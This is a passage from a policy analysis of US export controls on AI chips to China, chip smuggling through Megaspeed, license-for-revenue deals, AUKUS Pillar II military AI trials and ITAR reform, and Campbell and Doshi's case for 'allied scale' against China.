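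Allen accepts that American restrictions strengthened Chinese leaders' desire for self-reliance, but dates the change to April 2018, when Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE. The memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers in 2019, before it faced any significant American controls, and had more than 800 people working full time on the effort. Loosening the rules now might therefore do little to calm Chinese fears of future restrictions.

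He also distinguishes between wanting an industry and being able to build it. China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the equipment to make them. The equipment for advanced processors is much more complex, and he said in December 2025 that SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, had been stuck for years at the 7-nanometer generation, which its foreign competitors reached in 2018. Controls can't explain all of that gap, but being unable to buy extreme ultraviolet machines makes it much harder to close.

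### Smuggled and rented chips

Some advanced chips appear to have reached China despite the rules, and Chinese companies legally rented others in foreign data centers. The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. In October 2023 BIS extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and within four days the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

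Megaspeed ended that year with only $5.7 million in cash. After the Chinese technology company Alibaba committed to become its main customer, Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers needed no license because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers.

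Jensen Huang, who stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned later that month, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be getting some chips into China. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting them. Senators asked how many chips Nvidia's customers had sent to Megaspeed, and McGuire found Huang's answers evasive. Without that number, nobody can say how much the alleged diversion weakened the controls.

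### How much computing power China lost

Allen thinks the controls have made a meaningful difference. He calls computing resources the largest single advantage the United States has over China in AI, and he thinks the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China without the Biden administration's ban. That is an expert's judgment about a hypothetical. He gives no figure for China's total computing capacity, which smuggled and rented chips would make hard to calculate.

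The Chinese companies' own complaints are better evidence. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A vice president in Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the company's most severe problem. According to Allen, Liang also said that the restrictions forced Chinese firms to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. The controls made DeepSeek's work more expensive, but it still built models that competed with American ones.

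Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties in 21 applications that BIS had approved at least in part by May 2026, according to a House committee's account reported in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). BIS allowed 879,868. The gap suggests unmet demand, although sellers have a reason to ask for more than they expect to ship. They would have little reason to ask for this many if Chinese chips already met their customers' needs.

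The evidence therefore supports the claim that the controls slowed Chinese companies and raised their costs, but it does not show that the controls stopped the military uses Campbell cared about. An army may need far fewer chips than a commercial AI company, so even a small smuggling network might supply enough.

### The H20 and bargaining over controls

The second Trump administration first tightened the chip rules and then began granting licenses in exchange for revenue. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with Biden's limits, and in July it allowed sales again, as Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) recounts. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for licenses. The political scientist Jennifer Lind told Fortune (2025) that the deal suggested "political whim"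 rather than careful thought about Chinese military power, and called the deal ruinous for the control system.

The deal also raised legal questions. The Congressional Research Service noted that federal law bars BIS from charging fees for export licenses and that the Constitution prohibits export taxes. In a separate exchange that July, BIS lifted its license requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. The Biden administration had refused to bargain over such controls in the Geneva AI talks.

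The United States may benefit from relaxing chip export controls in exchange for concessions on minerals or tariffs, but doing so makes the controls harder to defend to allies. Japan and the Netherlands gave up sales because Washington said security required it. If Washington then bargains away its own restrictions, officials in those countries can reasonably ask why their companies should keep giving up sales.

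In January 2026 the administration went further and let companies apply to sell the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, with BIS reviewing each application case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Campbell's 2024 emphasis on dual-use technology seems to count against such sales, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on them or on the H20. He has kept working on the wider subject, and CNAS billed him as the featured guest at *Countering China’s Digital Silk Road*, its October 2025 event about China's technology exports.

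### Chip policy in late 2026

The Megaspeed scandal led the US to tighten its controls again. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to use advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever the data centers are. It also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule revives part of what the Diffusion Rule attempted, but for far fewer countries.

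The Commerce Department issued this rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the announcement by BIS (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said on November 20 that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it had licenses to do so. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, was more open to change. He said on November 29 that the government would tighten controls if it found that chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

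Congress may not wait for that finding. McGuire expects it to pass several measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, whatever the president negotiates. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines.

ASML is a Dutch company, and the Dutch government already decides which of those machines need a license. If it did not agree to a full ban, the United States would probably have to enforce one through the American technology inside the machines. Dutch officials were resisting that kind of pressure in January 2023, while Campbell was reporting progress with Japan.

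## Technology cooperation among allies and the argument for allied scale

American export controls cost some allied companies sales, but the technology partnerships that Campbell helped build could give members access to American technology and a role in developing it. He explained the thinking behind these partnerships in CSIS's *Harnessing Progress*, a public discussion in November 2024. He said that for decades most American specialists on Asia had treated the relationship with Beijing as central and allies as secondary. A small group had argued for working with allies first and dealing with China from the stronger position this would create. In July he had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that technology was "the greatest vehicle" for building such partnerships.

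### AI in AUKUS Pillar II

Pillar I of AUKUS is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other military technology, including AI, underwater drones, quantum devices and hypersonic weapons. Campbell said in June 2023 that work on Pillar II had begun, Janes reported, and Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the US Navy, gave AI and uncrewed vehicles as examples.

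In CNAS's *AUKUS* (2024), a public conversation held on April 3, viewers asked Campbell whether Pillar II would give priority to AI, quantum computing or cyber capabilities. He did not choose among them, but he described success as "clear, credible signs of programmatic successes", by which he meant equipment the three militaries could use rather than general research.

The best public example so far is from July 2025, when the three countries ran AI software they had developed together on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft during Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia. These aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines, and the crew must sort through a lot of sound. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, the software let the forces find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. The department gave no detection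 or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the software would work against a submarine that was trying to hide.

At the same exercise, the partners used AI on air, land and sea drones to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing. In March 2026, on Salisbury Plain in England, they shared drone and sensor data through a common command hub. These trials went beyond the general research Campbell wanted to avoid, but they are still some way from providing equipment that crews use every day.

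Campbell's audience in April 2024 also asked about adding Japan to Pillar II. He said the founders had always expected to bring in other countries, but that all three members would have to agree on when and how. American officials had been urging Japan to protect secrets more strictly and hold officials accountable for them, and he said Japan had taken "some of those steps, but not all of them".

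The Washington Times (2024) reported that the three leaders said that September they were "exploring opportunities" with Japan on maritime drones. Canada, New Zealand and South Korea received only a promise of consultations. Japan has since joined a trial in which the partners used underwater sound signals to give a submerged drone new tasks. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* called the invitations premature because the three founders had not yet settled how to fund their own projects.

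### The rules that slow military sharing

An American company that wants to send a weapon, a design file or technical advice abroad normally needs a license under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. Richard Fontaine, who interviewed Campbell at CNAS, pointed out that the rules could stop an engineer in one AUKUS country from working on a project in another, even though the three governments share extremely sensitive intelligence. Campbell said that for decades the main American goal had been to guard defense technology closely, and that working with allies required rethinking the institutions built to protect it.

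Congress passed a law in December 2023 to exempt most AUKUS trade from licensing. The State Department then proposed a list of technologies that would still need a license. It included everything covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles and large drones. The National Law Review explained that this included cruise missiles and many uncrewed aircraft. Gilday had compared AI to the cap on a water bottle and the vehicle to the bottle. Under the proposal, companies might have been able to share the AI while waiting for a license to share the vehicle.

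Secrecy is a separate problem because the exemption allows transfers of classified items but leaves other American security requirements in place. Some British and Australian dual nationals need a clearance equivalent to the American "Secret" level. Military AI makes this harder because software that recognizes submarines has to be trained on recordings of submarines, which navies guard closely. Companies also struggle with three different sets of cybersecurity standards.

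At the Senate hearing on July 30, 2024, Risch said the State Department had held AUKUS back by excluding "the exact technologies we need". Campbell replied, "I do believe AUKUS is game changing", and said the steps already taken gave him confidence in it, but he did not defend the exclusions in that reply. A written answer to Senator Tim Kaine, submitted in Campbell's name, said the partners needed to "streamline regulations" and "demonstrate tangible AUKUS progress", which concedes part of Risch's point.

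Three weeks after the hearing, the department issued a revised rule, which took effect on September 1. The rule no longer excluded certain drone-related items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024). But PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions* notes that the department still estimated the list would keep about 18 percent of license requests for Australia and Britain outside the exemption.

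The final version, the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), added an exemption for equipment that supports the three countries' forces abroad. The department refused a request to let Australia and Britain approve transfers to other allies on their own authority. Japanese companies that join a Pillar II project therefore can't count on the license-free treatment that British and Australian companies receive.

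Risch's complaint still applied in 2026. David Nockels, who leads Pillar II in Australia, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that the excluded list "remains a barrier". He also said the exemption was being used, with about 620 registered Australian organizations and more than A$460 million in license-free exports to the United States and Britain. Australia was lobbying Congress to change how American law treats items under the missile agreement, so the State Department cannot solve the whole problem by itself.

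### Pillar II in 2026

AUKUS survived the second Trump administration's review, which ended in December 2025 with a promise to move faster, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS goes full steam ahead as partners shift from review to delivery* (2025). On May 30, 2026, the three defense ministers announced the first "signature project", a set of payloads and supporting systems for underwater drones, to be delivered starting in 2027. They also promised to shorten the list of excluded technologies, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026).

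The project gives Pillar II a clearer purpose. The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* had reported a common complaint that the pillar was a "solution in search of a problem", with too many priorities to produce quick results. But the first payloads will come from each country's own program, with joint development to follow, and Australia plans to use systems it was already considering. The early deliveries will therefore show whether the three navies can use each other's equipment, which is useful but less ambitious than developing it together.

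Nockels rejected the charge that Pillar II had delivered nothing in five years and said much of the work was classified. That may be true, but it leaves the public with little evidence for judging the program. Pillar II also has no large budget of its own in Australia. Nockels said this was deliberate, because a project inside the regular defense program already has a part of the military that wants to buy the result. Australian companies have won contracts totaling just over A$14 million through Pillar II's two innovation competitions.

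### The Quad, India and South Korea

The Quad's work on AI is civilian and much smaller. In September 2024 the four countries announced about $7.5 million for joint research on AI, robotics and sensors in farming. They also completed a memorandum on semiconductor supply chains, which commits them to cooperate on disruptions but creates no new supply. When Campbell discussed the Quad at CSIS, he talked mainly about persuading leaders to take part. He said India had been the most hesitant at first and had since become "in many respects, the driving force".

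The US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) began in January 2023. That June, during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Washington, the American company Micron announced a plant in Gujarat to assemble and test memory chips. Indian subsidies cover most of the cost, so iCET's contribution is unclear. A second project, a factory to make chips for military sensors and communications, was still only a plan when Biden left office. The Trump administration renamed the initiative in February 2025 and promised a roadmap for AI infrastructure.

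Cooperation among the United States, Japan and South Korea has produced the least on chips. At Camp David in August 2023, the three leaders agreed to test an early-warning system for supply-chain disruptions, and in June 2024 their commerce and industry ministers pledged to work together on semiconductors. They announced no joint chip project at either meeting. Campbell had worked hard to bring Tokyo and Seoul together despite their historical disputes, and the meetings themselves were an achievement. But South Korea's main chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had large factories in China to protect.

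### The case for allied scale

After leaving office, Campbell argued in *Underestimating China*, a Foreign Affairs essay written with Doshi, that the United States can no longer match China alone (Campbell and Doshi, 2025). They propose that the United States and its allies pool their economic, industrial, technological and military capacity, an approach they call allied scale.

They distinguish size from scale. A country has scale when it can turn its size into lower costs, more talent and greater output. Britain industrialized first and dominated world trade, but its methods spread to larger countries that could use them at greater scale. Between 1870 and 1910, British steel production doubled to 6.5 million tons, while American production grew sixfold to 23 million. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by half. Some British thinkers wanted to compensate by binding the settler colonies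 more closely to Britain, but the effort came too late and the colonies went their own way.

Campbell and Doshi think the United States is now in Britain's position. China has twice the manufacturing capacity of the United States, about 200 times its shipbuilding capacity and the world's largest navy. It also produces more active patents and highly cited scientific papers each year. Campbell and Doshi accept that China has an aging population, heavy debt and slowing growth, but expect these problems to matter less over the next few decades than many Americans hope. Some even have strategic uses. As the housing market fell, for instance, Beijing redirected credit to industry.

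The United States produces about 15 percent of the world's manufactured goods, half of China's share of about 30 percent. When Campbell and Doshi add Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, New Zealand and the European Union to the US total, the group accounts for roughly half of world manufacturing, compared with a third for China. On these figures, the other members supply about 70 percent of the group's output, so Washington would depend mainly on factories outside US jurisdiction.

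They make a similar comparison for whole economies. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy is worth about $30 trillion and the American one $24 trillion, while the full group has more than twice China's total. This adjustment makes sense for soldiers' pay or concrete, which China pays for at Chinese prices, but less for advanced chips and chipmaking machines, which Chinese companies buy at world prices. At market exchange rates, the group's lead is larger, $60 trillion to $18 trillion.

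Campbell and Doshi want Japanese and South Korean companies to help build American ships, and the United States to give allies more of its best military technology. The United States and its allies would protect their industries from Chinese exports with shared tariffs or regulations, and respond together if Beijing put economic pressure on any of them. Campbell and Doshi also blame slow technology transfer on "a bureaucratic alliance" between a State Department worried about proliferation and a Defense Department worried about losing its edge. Risch had made a similar point to Campbell in 2024.

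The essay contains little about AI and more about chips. Campbell and Doshi cite American AI breakthroughs as one reason for the overconfidence they criticize, and suggest that AI in robots may help China cope with a shortage of workers. They want Taiwanese companies to build semiconductor plants in the United States, and Japanese or Taiwanese companies to make older kinds of chips there. They also propose common investment rules, export controls and research protections to keep technology from reaching China. These measures would go beyond the equipment controls that Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted.

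Advanced chips are probably the best example for their argument, although they don't develop it. An American company such as Nvidia designs the processor, but a Taiwanese company usually manufactures it with Dutch and Japanese machines, often for use with South Korean memory. No member of the group could easily replace the others. China's advantage in steel or cement doesn't help it much with advanced chips, which suggests that total output is a poor guide to who leads in AI.

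### Whether the totals amount to power

Campbell and Doshi acknowledge that without coordination, the allies' combined advantages "will remain largely theoretical". In *Balancing a Bigger China*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Doshi agrees with critics that the allied-scale strategy is challenging.

AUKUS gives some idea of how hard this kind of allied coordination would be. Three English-speaking countries that already shared intelligence took three years to exempt most of their arms trade from licensing, and they are still negotiating over the rest. A common tariff wall would involve many more governments, most of which trade heavily with China. India is an especially uncertain member. Campbell and Doshi include its economy in their totals, but Campbell had told the Senate that India had its own interests and would "never be a formal ally or partner of the United States".

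Other critics think Americans exaggerate the threat. Jude Blanchette and Ryan Hass had argued in Foreign Affairs' *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself* that throughout the last century the United States overestimated its rivals and underestimated itself, and often made serious mistakes as a result. Campbell and Doshi grant that Washington may have overestimated Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. They reply that none of those countries was larger than the United States on as many measures as China is, and that complacency is now the greater danger. In an interview with ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider, Doshi accepted a comparison between allied scale and insurance, saying that China may stumble but that it would be unwise to bet on it.

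The insurance argument is persuasive up to a point, but the cost of the policy depends partly on what China wants. Scobell and He (2026) call the essay a "timely corrective" to American overconfidence, yet they think the wider debate is obsessed with China's capabilities and pays too little attention to its intentions. A count of Chinese ships cannot show whether Beijing plans to use them. But intentions can change faster than a navy can, which is a good reason for military planners to start with capabilities, though a weaker reason for permanent economic barriers against China.

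Beijing has long condemned AUKUS and the Quad as bloc politics, and Campbell and Doshi call their own proposal a "bloc". They answered this kind of objection in a September 2025 essay for The New York Times, which The Salt Lake Tribune ran as *America alone can't match China. With allies, it just might*. They wrote that they aimed to balance China because containing it was impossible. But shared barriers to Chinese exports go far beyond the selective restrictions Campbell favored in 2019, and Chinese leaders would have trouble distinguishing such barriers from containment.

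### Allies under American tariffs

In April 2024 Campbell predicted that partnerships such as AUKUS and the Quad had enough momentum to continue "under almost any political circumstances". AUKUS has continued so far, but relations with India have been harder to maintain. After Trump imposed high tariffs on Indian goods in 2025, Modi visited China for the first time in seven years, and he and Xi agreed to work as partners. Campbell and Doshi cited the visit as evidence that American tariffs were helping Beijing.

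They accepted some pressure on allies. Doshi told Schneider that he strongly disagreed with critics who called allied scale an idealistic dream that had made sense five years earlier. He thought Trump could achieve it with more coercion than Biden had used, and conceded that Biden might have used too little. He thought eight to ten well-designed deals might be enough.

By September 2025, he and Campbell thought Trump was using American leverage for the wrong things. Trump was pressing Japan to buy more American rice, for example, instead of seeking a joint barrier against subsidized Chinese goods. A month after the H20 deal, they also warned that giving China access to American semiconductors in exchange for vague promises would do lasting damage.

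Doshi's 2026 essay describes a deeper rift. Trump had threatened to seize territory from a NATO ally, dismissed allied concerns about the Iran war and hesitated to support Japan against Chinese economic pressure. Doshi still thinks the alliances can be repaired, because they survived earlier quarrels over Vietnam, the dollar and Iraq. He also points to Vice President JD Vance, who in February 2026 called for a "trading bloc among allies and partners".

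The earlier quarrels are only partly reassuring. During most of them, American allies depended on the United States for protection from the Soviet Union and had little Soviet trade to lose. But China is a major trading partner for most American allies, so an ally that loses confidence in the United States today has more reason to seek an accommodation with China.

Doshi suggests starting with small projects that rebuild trust. Allies would invest in American industry and get access to American technology and the American market in return. He also thinks allies may come to rely more on American AI models, which could help hold the alliances together. But that reliance could also strain them, since a government that has just faced American tariffs may worry about what Washington could demand in return for continued access to American AI.
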